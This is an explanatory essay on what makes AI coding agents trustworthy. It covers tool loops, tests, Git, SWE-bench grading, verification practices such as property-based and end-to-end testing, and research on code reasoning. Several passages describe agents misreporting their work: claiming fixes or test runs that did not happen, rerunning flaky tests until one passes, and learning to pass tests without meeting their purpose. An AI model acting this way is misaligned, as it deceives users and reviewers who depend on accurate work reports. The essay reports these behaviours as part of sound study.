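# Does the trustworthiness of AI coding agents depend on running tests, checking branches and consulting documentation?

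## What a coding agent does and what trusting one means

A coding agent is a language model that works on a programming task in repeated steps, using tools to read, edit and run code. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. A user gives the agent a request in ordinary language, often a bug report, and gets back a changed program with a short message describing the changes. Whether the user can rely on the program and the message depends partly on the model. It may also depend on whether the agent ran the program's tests, looked at the project's version history or read the documentation of the software it was using.

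### The agent loop

A chatbot that writes code does only part of this job. It returns text, and the user has to copy the code into a file, run it and report any error message. According to Anthropic's guide *How Claude Code works*, tools make the difference, since a model without them can only respond with text. In *What is agentic engineering?*, the software developer Simon Willison defines agents as programs that "run tools in a loop to achieve a goal", and he considers the ability to execute code the defining feature of coding agents.

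OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) includes a bug report about SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user reported that `kernS`, a function that turns text into an algebraic expression, crashed on `(2*x)/(x-1)` because it tried to use a variable before giving it a value. A chatbot could read the report and suggest a plausible correction without seeing the crash. A coding agent could search the project for `kernS`, read the function, run it on the reported text, see it fail, edit it and run it again.

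The model only produces text at each of these steps. Another piece of software, the scaffold (many developers say "harness"), gives the model its tools and instructions and carries out its actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex. The scaffold sends the model a prompt containing general instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working folder and the user's request. The model returns either a request for a tool call, such as a command to run in the terminal, or a final message, which ends the turn. After each tool call, the scaffold adds the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This can happen hundreds of times in one turn.

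Some of these tool calls are checks. In a verification loop, an agent changes code, runs a check, reads the result and revises the code based on it. Anthropic lists a typical sequence for the request "fix the failing tests": run the tests, read the errors, find and read the relevant files, edit them, then run the tests again.

The basic design does not force the agent to do this. In the simplest loop that Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes, work stops when the model judges that it has finished or needs more information. Users can add stricter rules, but without them an agent can edit a file, run nothing and report that the bug is fixed. This final message is the agent's work report, its account of what it changed, ran and established. The model writes the report as it writes any other text, and the scaffold does not compile it from a log.

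Willison explains in *How coding agents work* that a language model keeps no memory between calls, so the scaffold has to replay the whole conversation each time. When a long conversation exceeds the model's limit, both Codex and Claude Code replace it with a condensed version. An agent may therefore write its work report from a summary of a test run that it can no longer see in full. A more complete record may still exist elsewhere. Claude Code, for example, saves each message, tool call and result in a file on the user's computer.

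### Tests, version control and documentation

A test is a short piece of code that runs part of a program on a known input and compares the result with the expected one. The comparison is an assertion, a statement that must hold or the test fails. The developers who fixed the SymPy bug added this one:

`assert kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)") == 2*x/(x-1)`

Somebody had to know that the expression on the right is the correct answer. Whatever decides the correct result of a test is called a test oracle. Here the oracle was a person working on SymPy, but when an agent writes its own tests, the agent also supplies the expected answers.

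Programmers usually use a program called a test runner to run many tests together. It reports the outcome partly through an exit code, a number that a program returns when it ends. pytest is a common test runner for Python. According to pytest's *Exit codes*, 0 means that all tests passed, 1 that some failed and 5 that the runner found no tests. A run that finds no tests is easy to mistake for a pass because it also has no failures.

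Many tests are unrelated to the bug being fixed. Regression tests check that what worked before a change still works after it, and large projects accumulate thousands of them. Teams often run them through continuous integration, which Microsoft's *What is continuous integration?* defines as building and testing code automatically whenever a team member commits a change. The team then doesn't have to rely on the author's word that the tests passed.

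"Commit" is a term from version control, the practice of recording how a project's files change over time. The most popular system for this is Git. A Git repository is a folder together with the recorded history of its files, and Git's own glossary defines a commit as a single point in that history. A branch is a line of development that can move ahead separately from the others until someone merges it back. A diff is a comparison between two states of the files, with a minus sign before each removed line and a plus sign before each added one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) includes a short one from Django, a Python framework for building websites, where the rule for valid usernames wrongly accepted a name with a line break at the end:

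```diff
- regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+$'
+ regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+\Z'
```

A reviewer can take in this change at a glance, without reading the rest of the file.

When Claude Code starts work in a repository, it has access to the current branch, any uncommitted changes and the recent commits. An agent can use this information to notice that it is on the wrong branch, that the user has unfinished work in the same files, or that someone added an odd-looking line deliberately. Willison points out in *Using Git with coding agents* that every copy of a repository normally includes the full history, so an agent can search it without a network connection. He also warns against treating the history as a permanent record, because Git has commands for rewriting it and agents are good at using them. He suggests thinking of it as "a deliberately authored story" about the project.

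A coding agent can consult documentation in the project itself, including instruction files written for agents, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. It can also read library manuals, which set out what each function expects and returns, and search the web, where sources range from official release notes to forum answers of unknown quality. Both Codex and Claude Code offer a web search tool. All these sources give someone's description of how software should behave, possibly in a different version from the one installed, whereas a test run shows how the software behaved on that machine with that input.

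### How SWE-bench builds and grades a task

Much of the evidence on coding agents comes from SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks built from real problems that programmers had already solved. The original, *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), took its problems from GitHub, the most popular site for hosting Git repositories. Users there file issues, which describe a bug or request a feature. A developer may respond with a pull request, a set of proposed changes that the project's maintainers can review and merge.

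Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the new tests on the code before and after the human fix. They discarded candidates that would not install or run properly and those in which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

For each task, the agent receives the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix. On average, the issue is 195 words long, the codebase has 438,000 lines, and the human solution adds or removes about 33 lines. The agent has to find the code that needs changing and produce a patch, a diff that the graders can apply to the repository. It has no access to the human solution, called the gold patch, or to the tests that came with it.

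Those hidden tests decide the outcome. The graders apply the agent's patch and run two groups of tests:

- **Fail-to-pass tests** failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they check whether the agent has solved the problem in the issue. The SymPy assertion above is one of them.
- **Pass-to-pass tests** passed both before and after the human fix. They are regression tests, and they check whether the agent has broken something else.

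A task counts as resolved only if every test in both groups passes. The resolve rate, which most studies report, is the share of tasks an agent resolves.

During a benchmark task, an agent can run the tests already in the repository or write its own based on the issue, but this design prevents it from running the new tests that will decide whether it has fixed the problem. It may therefore pass every test it runs and still fail the task.

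The tools available also vary between experiments. In the original 2023 experiments, a search program picked out some files and the model wrote a patch from them, with no loop. More recent evaluations use agents. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a setup in which the research organization's standard agent has a terminal and tools for editing files. Epoch AI cuts off network access and deletes all Git history later than the issue to prevent fix retrieval, in which an agent finds the known solution instead of working one out. Such an agent can run tests and read the project's files but cannot open a web page, so its resolve rate does not measure the value of searching the web.

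SWE-bench Verified, one of two later versions of the benchmark that come up often, is a selection of 500 tasks from the original. OpenAI released it in August 2024 together with the benchmark's creators. Some of the original issues were too vague to solve, and some tests rejected valid solutions. To filter these out, 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 of the tasks, with three developers checking each one. OpenAI dropped a task if any of the three found a serious problem with it.

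SWE-bench Verified covers a narrow kind of work. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, report that 87% of its tasks are bug fixes and that nearly half come from Django. The reviewers estimated that an experienced engineer who knew the code could finish about 90% of them in under an hour. A result on Verified is good evidence about small repairs to well-known Python projects, but weaker evidence about designing a new feature or working in a company's private code.

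*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), from the company Scale AI, is designed to test coding agents on longer and more varied tasks. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, including projects in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. It leaves out trivial edits, and the human solutions average 107 lines across about four files. Anyone can download 731 of the tasks. Another 858 are kept secret for later checks on whether developers have tuned their models to the public ones, and 276 come from private code that Scale AI bought from startups.

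Agents also get more guidance on Pro than on Verified. They receive a rewritten problem description, a list of requirements based on the hidden tests and, where necessary, the exact names of the functions and classes those tests use. This makes a good solution less likely to fail over a name, but it also tells the agent more about how its work will be graded. Partly because of faulty tests, OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026 and later, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, retracted its recommendation of Pro.

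### Trust and trustworthiness

A high resolve rate may lead people to trust an agent whether or not it deserves that trust. *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (Aleti, Ray and colleagues, 2026) defines trust as a person's decision to rely on an AI system, and trustworthiness as the properties of the system that justify relying on it. Developers may trust an often-wrong agent because its code looks professional, or refuse to use one that is nearly always right. A survey of developers' confidence measures their trust but cannot show whether that trust is well placed.

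Their paper sets out a position and reports no experiments. It lists many properties that make an agent trustworthy, including correctness, reliability, cost, ease of maintenance, privacy, fairness, traceability (people can link a result to the inputs and process behind it) and epistemic humility (the agent recognizes and communicates uncertainty and limitations). Aleti and colleagues argue that no single property is enough and that some of what matters is hard to measure. They also argue that failures may become hard to diagnose without adequate oversight, but that human attention will limit how much agents can do if people have to verify everything by hand.

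Tests, version control and documentation have little bearing on some of these properties, such as fairness or privacy. They bear much more directly on three questions:

- **Is the work correct?** The patch should do what the user needed and leave the rest of the program intact.
- **Is the account of it true?** If the work report mentions a passing test run, that run should have taken place, with that result and on the final version of the code.
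- **Can someone else check it?** Another person or program should be able to confirm the result without relying on the agent's word, for instance by reading the diff or rerunning the tests.

An agent can do well on one of these and badly on another. It might fix the SymPy bug correctly but describe a test run that never happened, or admit that it could not run the tests and submit a wrong patch. SWE-bench measures only correctness, and only as far as its hidden tests check it. It does not grade the work report, so an agent loses no points for misdescribing its work.

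People who build and study coding agents disagree about what mainly makes an agent trustworthy. Some think it is the use of checking tools, because a test result, a commit history or a manual can correct the model's assumptions. Others think the model's own reasoning matters more, since a model that misunderstands the problem will choose the wrong checks or misread their results. Still others think trust requires checks the agent does not control, because an agent that chooses its own tests and writes its own report is evaluating its own work.

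## The view that agents earn trust by checking their work

Developers who hold this view expect a coding agent to make mistakes, but trust it when it can find them by running the software and fix them before a person sees the result. Osmani (2026), in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, makes this argument from inside Anthropic, which sells Claude Code and has an interest in customers giving it more work. *Agentic Verification* (2026), an essay in Osmani's newsletter, had made much the same case a month earlier, so the two count as one source. Willison, who works independently, reached part of the same position in a different way in March 2025.

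### Evidence from outside the model

The argument starts from the observation that the look of a model's code shows little about whether it is correct, because a model produces right and wrong code in the same way and both look finished. Willison (2025), in *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes*, notes that code written by a model usually has good variable names, convincing comments and a logical structure, which can lull a reader into a false sense of security. In an essay, Osmani describes an agent that cannot verify its output as essentially guessing.

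Running the code provides information that the model did not write. If a model calls `text.remove_commas()`, which does not exist in Python, the program stops with an error that names the missing function. Willison was answering developers who had lost confidence in language models after seeing invented functions like this one, commonly called hallucinations. He considers them the least harmful kind of hallucination, because the error appears as soon as someone runs the code. A reader of an essay needs knowledge or research to spot an invented fact, whereas code comes with "a powerful form of fact checking for free". In Python, though, the error appears only when the program reaches the faulty line, so an invented function in a rarely used part of the program can go unnoticed through many runs.

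Agents can also use signals from type checkers, which look for mismatches such as text where a number belongs, and linters, which flag suspicious patterns in code. Anthropic's *Building verification loops in Claude Code with skills* (2026) lists both, along with tests and errors from the running program.

An agent that can check its own work can find errors and try to correct them many times before a person looks at the result. Without a check, it depends on a person to read the diff, run the tests, open the app and report what went wrong, which Osmani calls the slowest and most expensive feedback loop. He writes that he would "always prefer a much better feedback loop to a slightly better model".

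The last step is delegation. According to Osmani's account of the team, a person who has to check everything can supervise only one or two agents at a time, but with verification loops the same person can run dozens or hundreds. The checks also take little effort, since agents can write a test in minutes and it then runs as ordinary software. When an agent keeps making the same mistake, the team can add a test or a rule in CLAUDE.md against it. A person remains responsible for what ships, but reviews evidence as well as diffs.

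Willison's argument does not go this far, because he thinks the real risk is mistakes that running the code does not instantly expose, which he says happen all the time. In his view, neither careful review nor a comprehensive set of tests proves that code does the right thing, so developers have to try it themselves. Running the code catches crashes, but delegating to hundreds of agents also requires checks that catch code that runs but gives the wrong answer.

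### One bug through the loop

Consider an online shop that receives prices as text and converts them to numbers with this function:

```python
def parse_price(text):
    return float(re.search(r"\d+(\.\d+)?", text).group())
```

The function takes the first number it finds, meaning a run of digits with an optional decimal part. It correctly turns "$45.99" into 45.99. Given "1,200.50", it stops at the comma and returns 1.0. Nothing crashes, so the shop would simply sell a 1,200-dollar item for one dollar. To make the error visible, someone has to state the right answer in a test:

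```python
def test_thousands_separator():
    assert parse_price("1,200.50") == 1200.50
```

The agent runs the test before changing the function, and pytest reports a failure: `assert 1.0 == 1200.5`. Willison, in *Red/green TDD*, explains why an agent should see the test fail first. A test that already passes may not exercise the new code at all, and its later pass would then mean nothing. Here the failure also gives the agent a clue, because 1.0 is what remains of the price if the function stops at the comma. The agent adds one line that removes commas:

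```diff
  def parse_price(text):
+     text = text.replace(",", "")
      return float(re.search(r"\d+(\.\d+)?", text).group())
```

The agent runs the test again, and this time the function returns 1200.5 and the test passes. The older test for "$45.99" still passes. The agent can now truthfully report that it reproduced the bug, fixed it and ran all the tests.

Many European shops write 19.99 as "19,99", and no test covered that format. The old function returned 19.0 for it, which is slightly too low. The new one removes the comma and returns 1999.0, a hundred times too much. Rerunning the tests would not reveal this, because nobody has written down what the function should do with such a price.

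### Tests that reach further

Osmani recommends three kinds of test that cover more than a few hand-picked examples. An end-to-end test runs the whole program as a user would. For the shop, it might open the site in a browser, put an item priced at "1,200.50" in the cart, check out and verify the total on the confirmation page. A unit test, like the one above, runs one small part alone, so it would still pass if the checkout page used an old copy of the parser or if the payment form never loaded. End-to-end tests catch these failures in the connections between parts. Willison's *Agentic manual testing* gives similar examples of programs that pass their tests but crash the server on startup or fail to show a crucial part of the screen.

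Osmani would choose end-to-end tests if he could have only one kind, because they are hard to fool. They can also show an agent more clearly what went wrong. In his example, a unit test reports only that it timed out after 30 seconds, while the end-to-end test produces a screenshot and a list of steps. From these, the agent can see that the "Place order" button stayed disabled because the payment form had not loaded. Osmani concedes that end-to-end tests are slower and less reliable than unit tests, and suggests keeping a small set for the most important things users do. If every test in that set uses dollar prices, the tests will still miss a bug that affects only prices written with a decimal comma, such as "19,99".

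A property-based test replaces the examples with a general rule. A library such as Hypothesis, for Python, then generates large numbers of inputs in search of one that breaks the rule. One rule for the parser is that writing an amount as text and reading it back should give the same amount:

```python
@given(st.integers())
def test_round_trip(cents):
    amount = cents / 100
    assert parse_price(f"{amount:,.2f}") == amount
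```

Hypothesis would soon try a negative number and find a second bug. The parser ignores minus signs, so it reads a refund of -0.01 as a charge of 0.01. Property-based tests are good at catching such edge cases. Osmani thinks this matters especially for agents, which tend to make up examples that fit their understanding of the code. But the person or agent who writes the rule still decides which kinds of input the test tries. This test writes every amount in the English style, so it would never produce "19,99".

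In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, some of them from Anthropic, built an agent that reads a function's code and documentation, works out properties that should hold and tests them. Using Claude Opus 4.1, the agent produced 984 bug reports on more than 100 popular Python packages. The researchers reviewed 50 of them and judged 56% to be valid bugs and 32% to be both valid and worth reporting. They then had the model score all the reports, and 86% of the top-scoring ones were valid.

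One of the bugs was in NumPy, a widely used numerical library. Its `wald` function draws random numbers from a distribution that contains only positive values, but the agent's test found negative ones. The agent's proposed fix was wrong, but the researchers traced the cause to a rounding problem and NumPy accepted their correction. In another case, the property the agent tested was wrong. The agent reported a bug in a date library because its `easter()` function sometimes returned a day other than Sunday, and the maintainers replied that this was intended for the Julian calendar. According to the team's paper, *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025), the agent decides whether a failed property is a real bug, with some guidance from a rubric. It can therefore report its own misunderstanding as a bug.

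A differential test gives the same inputs to two versions of a program and compares the results. One version serves as the oracle, so nobody has to write out the expected answers. Osmani recommends this for large migrations, in which the new system should behave like the old one, and suggests using random inputs or a sample of real traffic. The developers also keep a list of intended differences. The shop could run its old and new parsers on last month's prices and approve the change from 1.0 to 1200.5. If the sample included "19,99", the change from 19.0 to 1999.0 would stand out as unintended. Differential tests catch such changes, but they cannot show which version is right, and both are wrong about "19,99". They also miss any error that the two versions share.

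The same method works for new software if something comparable already exists. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini) describes how 16 agents at Anthropic wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, without active human intervention. The blogger shbhmrzd then compiled the same test programs with it and with GCC, a long-established compiler, and compared the outputs (*evaluating claude c compiler*, 2026). A physical device can also serve as the oracle. The developer 0x4d44 is building software that imitates a Raspberry Pi Pico, a small circuit board, and has connected real boards so that Claude can compare the two (*There's something odd happening in software engineering*).

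0x4d44 finds agents much less impressive at interface design, product decisions and software architecture, where no such reference exists. Matsakis (2026), in *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'*, proposes a partial remedy for judgments that no program can check, such as whether a set of tests is sufficient. The agent makes the judgment and saves a file with its reasons and the inputs it relied on. Continuous integration then confirms that the file exists and the inputs are accurate. If an input later changes, the check fails and the agent has to reconsider. Continuous integration doesn't check the reasons, but another agent can review them later and may notice something the first one missed.

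All these methods depend on how well the agent uses them. In *agentic testing*, Luu found that agents often apply a technique superficially when told only its name.

### Slow and flaky tests

A verification loop also depends on tests that give consistent results. A test is flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code, for example because a web page loads at varying speeds. Osmani warns that flaky tests train an agent to run them again instead of fixing the code.

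Suppose, for example, that one edit in 20 breaks the program and the test always catches it, but the test also fails at random in 10% of runs on working code. Out of 1,000 edits, the agent will see 50 failures from real faults and 95 false alarms. Most of the failures are therefore false alarms, which usually disappear when the agent reruns the test. The scaffold keeps earlier steps in the conversation, so the agent has a record of reruns working and is likely to try them again.

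A single rerun does little harm if a real fault makes the test fail every time, but some bugs are intermittent. If a bug makes the test fail in half of all runs, an agent that runs the test up to three times has a seven in eight chance of seeing it pass. The agent may then report the work as finished.

Slow tests cause a related problem because an agent runs them less often. It then makes several edits between runs, and it is harder to tell which one caused a failure. A slow test can also hit a time limit, and a rerun may then pass without any repair. Osmani advises saving heavier tests for just before a commit. He presents all this as practical advice and gives no figures for how often agents retry instead of repairing.

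### Anthropic's figures

Osmani's main figure is a gain of up to 10 percentage points in task success when a separate grader checked Claude's work against a rubric. The tests involved generating structured files, not repairing code. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports improvements of 8.4% on Word documents and 10.1% on PowerPoint files. The grader compares the finished file with the rubric without seeing the agent's reasoning. It then points out what needs to change, and the agent tries again.

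The launch post that Osmani links to, Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents*, credits the 10 points to the whole product, which includes more than a grader. Neither post gives the number of tasks or the success rate without the grader. The result somewhat supports having a separate reviewer, but it is little evidence for the value of running code, because the grader applies a written rubric.

Anthropic has also published figures from actual software development. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, with Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt, 2026) reports that the number of merged pull requests more than doubled between June and September 2026, while the share that the team had to revert, or undo, fell by more than 40%. Claude writes about 90% of this code and runs the tests before opening a pull request. Further automated tests and reviewing agents can block the merge. Depending on the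 risk, the change may then need approval from two people, one or none.

This fits the delegation argument, which predicts that people will check less by hand and a smaller share of the work will go wrong. But the total number of faults can still rise. If merges had exactly doubled and the share reverted had fallen by exactly 40%, the number of reverted changes would have risen by a fifth. Counting reverts also misses problems that nobody noticed or chose to undo, and the team can switch off some faulty features without reverting the code. Wang describes many safeguards working together, including a gradual release to users, and has no comparison group that went without them. To measure how much running code contributes, experiments have to remove execution and keep everything else the same.

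## The view that the model's own reasoning matters more

Before an agent can test anything, it has to choose an input and decide what the correct result would be. No test caught the repaired price parser's mistake with "19,99", because nobody had thought of European prices. A model that did think of them could have spotted the fault by reading the new line, then written a test for it. On this view, getting the code right depends mostly on the model's understanding, and running the code mainly confirms what a capable model already has right. *To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with and without permission to run code, and concludes that "agents benefit more from deeper reasoning than from more frequent environment interaction".

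Agents that write more tests do not necessarily fix more bugs. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied six models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, all using mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold whose only tool is a terminal. GPT-5.2 created new test files on 2.4% of the tasks and resolved 71.8%. Claude Opus 4.5 created them on 83.6% and resolved 74.4%, while Kimi K2 Thinking created them on 97.6% and resolved 63.4%. The researchers reran four models with prompts that encouraged or discouraged new test files. The number of resolved tasks changed by at most 13 out of 500, which was not statistically significant. But GPT-5.2 could still run the project's existing tests or try out code in the terminal, so this is evidence about writing new tests, not about running code in general.

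### Tracing code by hand

Desk checking means tracing a program by hand with a concrete input to find bugs without running it. A coding agent can do the same in text. It works out which branch the program takes and what value each variable holds, then compares the result with what the user asked for.

Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution*, give an example from Open Library, an online book catalogue. An agent wrote this function to decide whether a format such as "paperback" or "DVD" belongs to something other than a book (type labels omitted):

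```python
def is_nonbook(binding, nonbooks):
    return any(word in binding for word in nonbooks)
```

In Python, `word in binding` checks whether one text contains another, and `any` returns True as soon as one of the checks succeeds. With a shortened list of three words, the trace for two inputs looks like this:

| Word from the list | Is it in "DVD"? | Is it in "dvd"? |
|---|---|---|
| "Audiobook" | no | no |
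| "DVD" | yes, so stop | no |
| "Audio Cassette" | not reached | no |
| Result | True | False |

The second result is wrong, because a "dvd" is not a book either. Python treats uppercase and lowercase letters as different characters, so one fix is to convert both texts to lowercase before comparing them. The function gives the right answer for the four values the agent tested, "DVD", "Audiobook", "paperback" and "Hardcover", but the patch failed a hidden test that used "dvd".

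An agent can also reason about many inputs at once by stating what must be true before the function runs (preconditions) and after it runs (postconditions). One precondition is that `binding` must be text, because searching inside `None`, Python's marker for a missing value, causes an error. After the call, the result must be True exactly when `binding` contains one of the words, regardless of capitalization. The function's result for "dvd" violates this postcondition.

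In a large project, a trace often has to cross several functions. Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, describe two patches for Django that should print the last two digits of a year, even for years before 1000:

```python
format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]
'%02d' % (self.data.year % 100)
```

The first patch crashes because the Django file defines its own `format`, which expects a date. One model assumed the patch called Python's built-in `format`, which would turn the year 476 into "0476". It concluded that both patches give "76" and judged them equivalent. When instructed to trace each step, the agent looked up the definition and found the problem. Running the patch once would also have exposed it.

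### How accurate this reasoning is

Ugare and Chandra's instructions are a template that requires the agent to state what each patch changes and trace the relevant tests through both patches before giving a verdict. The agent can read the repository but cannot run its code. On 170 deliberately difficult pairs of patches, the template raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy in predicting whether both would get the same test results from 78.2% to 88.8%, but the agent took almost three times as many steps. Accuracy reached 93% when the agent compared each of another 200 patches with the human fix. It could read that fix and the hidden tests, which an agent repairing a new bug does not have.

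Predicting exact values is harder, especially in longer runs. In *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026) tested models without tools on 400 cases from Python and C++ programs. GPT-5.6-sol with a high reasoning setting predicted the final output correctly in 93.0% of the shorter runs and 77.0% of the longer ones. It correctly predicted the values of variables partway through or just after a loop only about 65% of the time. With reasoning at its minimum, it scored 46.2% on the shorter runs, so deliberate reasoning matters. But on one routine from NetworkX, a Python library for analyzing networks, the best model answered only 6 of 120 questions correctly.

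The same paper describes an experiment in which Meta trained a small model on records of program runs. The training raised the model's accuracy on a test of output prediction from 44.6% to 73.9% but did not make it better at repairing code. Its resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified went from 18.6% to 18.4%. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) found in *CoRE* that models sometimes predict the right final output while getting the intermediate steps wrong.

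Even so, predicted results can be good enough to train an agent. In *SWE-World*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2026) replaced real execution during training with a model that predicts what a program or test would print. An agent using Qwen2.5-Coder-32B improved from 6.2% to 52.0% on SWE-bench Verified, and to 55.0% after reinforcement learning. However, the predictor was trained on recordings of real runs and was given the human fix for each task, which the agent did not have.

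### Agentless and the role of the scaffold

In *Agentless*, Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model needed to direct its own work at all. Their system followed a fixed sequence of finding the relevant code, generating 40 candidate patches and selecting one. With GPT-4o, it resolved 96 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a subset of the original benchmark, the best result among the open-source systems they compared. SWE-agent, which lets the model choose each step, resolved 55 with the same model.

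Agentless did run tests, though, and they helped. When it chose the most common patch without testing, it resolved 77 tasks. Filtering the patches with existing tests raised this to 81, and adding tests that the model wrote to reproduce the bug raised it to 96. Many of these new tests were wrong. Of the 213 that reproduced the reported problem, only 94 passed with the human fix, partly because some issue descriptions left out necessary details.

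More recent comparisons disagree about how much the scaffold matters. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 terminal tasks. Changing the scaffold moved the success rate by 0 to 8 percentage points, and changing the model moved it by 4 to 10. But *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026), an analysis of public leaderboard entries, found a median spread of 15.6 points between scaffolds using the same model and 12.0 points between models in the same scaffold. Those entries also differ in other ways, such as how much effort each team put in. Neither comparison separates the effect of reasoning from the effect of running code, because a scaffold affects both.

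### DeskCheck

Liu and colleagues first examined 7,955 records of agents working on SWE-bench tasks. In 67% of them, the agent reasoned at least once about what a piece of code would do when run. The agents resolved 69.8% of the tasks in which they did this and 50.8% of the others. This is a correlation, and the records come from different models and scaffolds, so stronger models may account for part of the gap.

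The researchers then built DeskCheck, a scaffold that requires such reasoning. It divides each task into five stages. In the first, the model only explores the project. In the second, it runs no tests while it looks for the code to change. DeskCheck maps which functions call which and selects several paths through the program. For each path, the model invents an input and traces it to find where the behavior departs from what the issue asks for.

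This helped with a bug in the web browser qutebrowser, which crashed when its settings contained the wrong type of value. The issue suggested a problem in code that loops over the settings. Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 tested seven of the eight functions involved but missed the eighth, which crashes without looping. DeskCheck, using the same model, found it by tracing the calls.

In the third stage, the model writes a patch, lists some inputs with the outputs they should produce, and traces the patch on each input. One task, from the server automation tool Ansible, required a function to raise an error when a parent process calls it. DeskCheck's first patch checked the wrong condition, but the trace showed that the parent process would not get the error, and the model corrected the patch. Mini-SWE-agent made the same mistake, spent 14 steps trying to set up a test with multiple processes,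 and submitted its patch untested.

The fourth stage is an audit, in which the model starts a new conversation, lists the requirements in the issue and traces an example for each. This catches omissions but also raises false alarms. Across three models, the audit reported problems in 804 attempts. The repair step rejected the audit's findings in 262 of these, and 126 of those 262 attempts passed the hidden tests.

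In the last stage, the model generates unusual inputs and works out the correct output for each before it writes any tests. It then runs the tests and repairs the patch if any test fails. For the Open Library function, it generated "dvd", an empty string and a missing value.

Liu and colleagues evaluated DeskCheck on all 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, with network access off and the Git history removed. With MiniMax-M3, the resolve rate rose from 54.7% under mini-SWE-agent to 65.3% under DeskCheck, and with GPT-5.6-Luna it rose from 53.1% to 59.4%. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it rose from 42.8% under a scaffold based on Claude Code to 51.2% under DeskCheck. DeskCheck cost between 2 and 28 cents more per task.

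To find out where the gain came from, they ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one component and keeps the rest fixed. They used MiniMax-M3 and 100 of the tasks, chosen to reflect the benchmark's mix of languages and difficulty. They first removed the required reasoning from every stage, then restored it one stage at a time:

| Stages with required reasoning | Resolve rate |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
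| Finding the code | 56% |
| Finding the code and repair | 58% |
| Finding the code, repair and audit | 61% |
| All of these, plus working out inputs and outputs before writing tests | 68% |

Mini-SWE-agent also resolved 53%, which suggests that dividing the work into stages did little by itself. Each percentage point is a single task, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance. The largest gain came from reasoning about inputs and expected outputs before writing tests. Every version, including the one at 53%, still wrote and ran tests, so the ablation supports combining reasoning with testing but does not show that reasoning can replace testing. In the full evaluation with MiniMax-M3, DeskCheck revised 109 patches in response to failed tests, and 78 of them then passed the hidden tests. Running the code evidently revealed mistakes that the earlier traces had not revealed.

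It is also unclear how much DeskCheck would help the strongest models. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired or removed 480 of the original benchmark's 731 public tasks because of defects such as tests for unstated requirements. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code resolves 99.4% of the 642 tasks in the new version, which leaves almost no room for improvement on this benchmark.

### What reading the code cannot reveal

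Defenders of testing reply that a program's behavior depends on more than its code. A model cannot tell from reading the code how long a database query will take on a particular machine or what an outside payment service will return today. The installed version of a library may differ from the one listed in the project's files, and the model's memory of the library may be out of date. When Ugare and Chandra's agent could not see a library's source code, it sometimes guessed what a function did from its name. Lin and colleagues suggest that running code may help with tasks such as improving a program's speed or finding security flaws that appear only at run time.

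Dan and colleagues found a case where the source code itself was misleading. Python saves compiled copies of source files and normally uses a file's size and timestamp to decide whether its copy is current. An agent had temporarily set its changes aside with Git and then restored them. This left an old compiled copy that still looked current, so the grading program loaded the code from before the fix, even though the source file showed the corrected version.

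Running code is also more reliable when the computation is long. Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, compared three methods on 40 algorithmic tasks. Writing code and running it beat reasoning in ordinary language by 31.6 percentage points. When the model wrote the code but worked out the result itself, the gain was only 0.15 points, so the advantage came almost entirely from running the code.

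Still, a test run can only check what the agent chose to test, and in DeskCheck the same model writes both the patch and the tests.

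## The view that trust needs checks the agent does not control

When a coding agent writes the patch, the tests and the work report, all the evidence that the patch works comes from one model. On this view, that evidence alone cannot justify trust, however many tools the agent has. Sion and April point out in *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) that standards for critical software have long required verification by someone independent of the developers.

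They describe three ways an agent's own tests can mislead. The agent may misread the request and build the same misreading into both the code and the tests. It may have learned to pass tests without fulfilling their purpose. Or it may write correct code but test only the cases it thought of, so a later change could break the others unnoticed.

### The oracle problem

In *The Humble Programmer* (1972), the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra called testing an effective way to show the presence of bugs but "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence". A test covers only the inputs it tries. The newsletter article *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes an exception for functions with finitely many inputs, because a tester can try them all. But the shop's price parser accepts any text, so no set of tests can cover everything it might receive.

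*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (2015), by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines the oracle problem as the difficulty of telling correct behavior from incorrect behavior for a given input. An oracle, which is a way of making that distinction, can come from a formal specification, something that already exists, such as an earlier version of the program, or an obvious sign of failure, such as a crash. Where none of these is enough, a person has to judge. Barr and colleagues note that an ideal oracle, which would always give the right answer, is unavailable in all but trivial cases.

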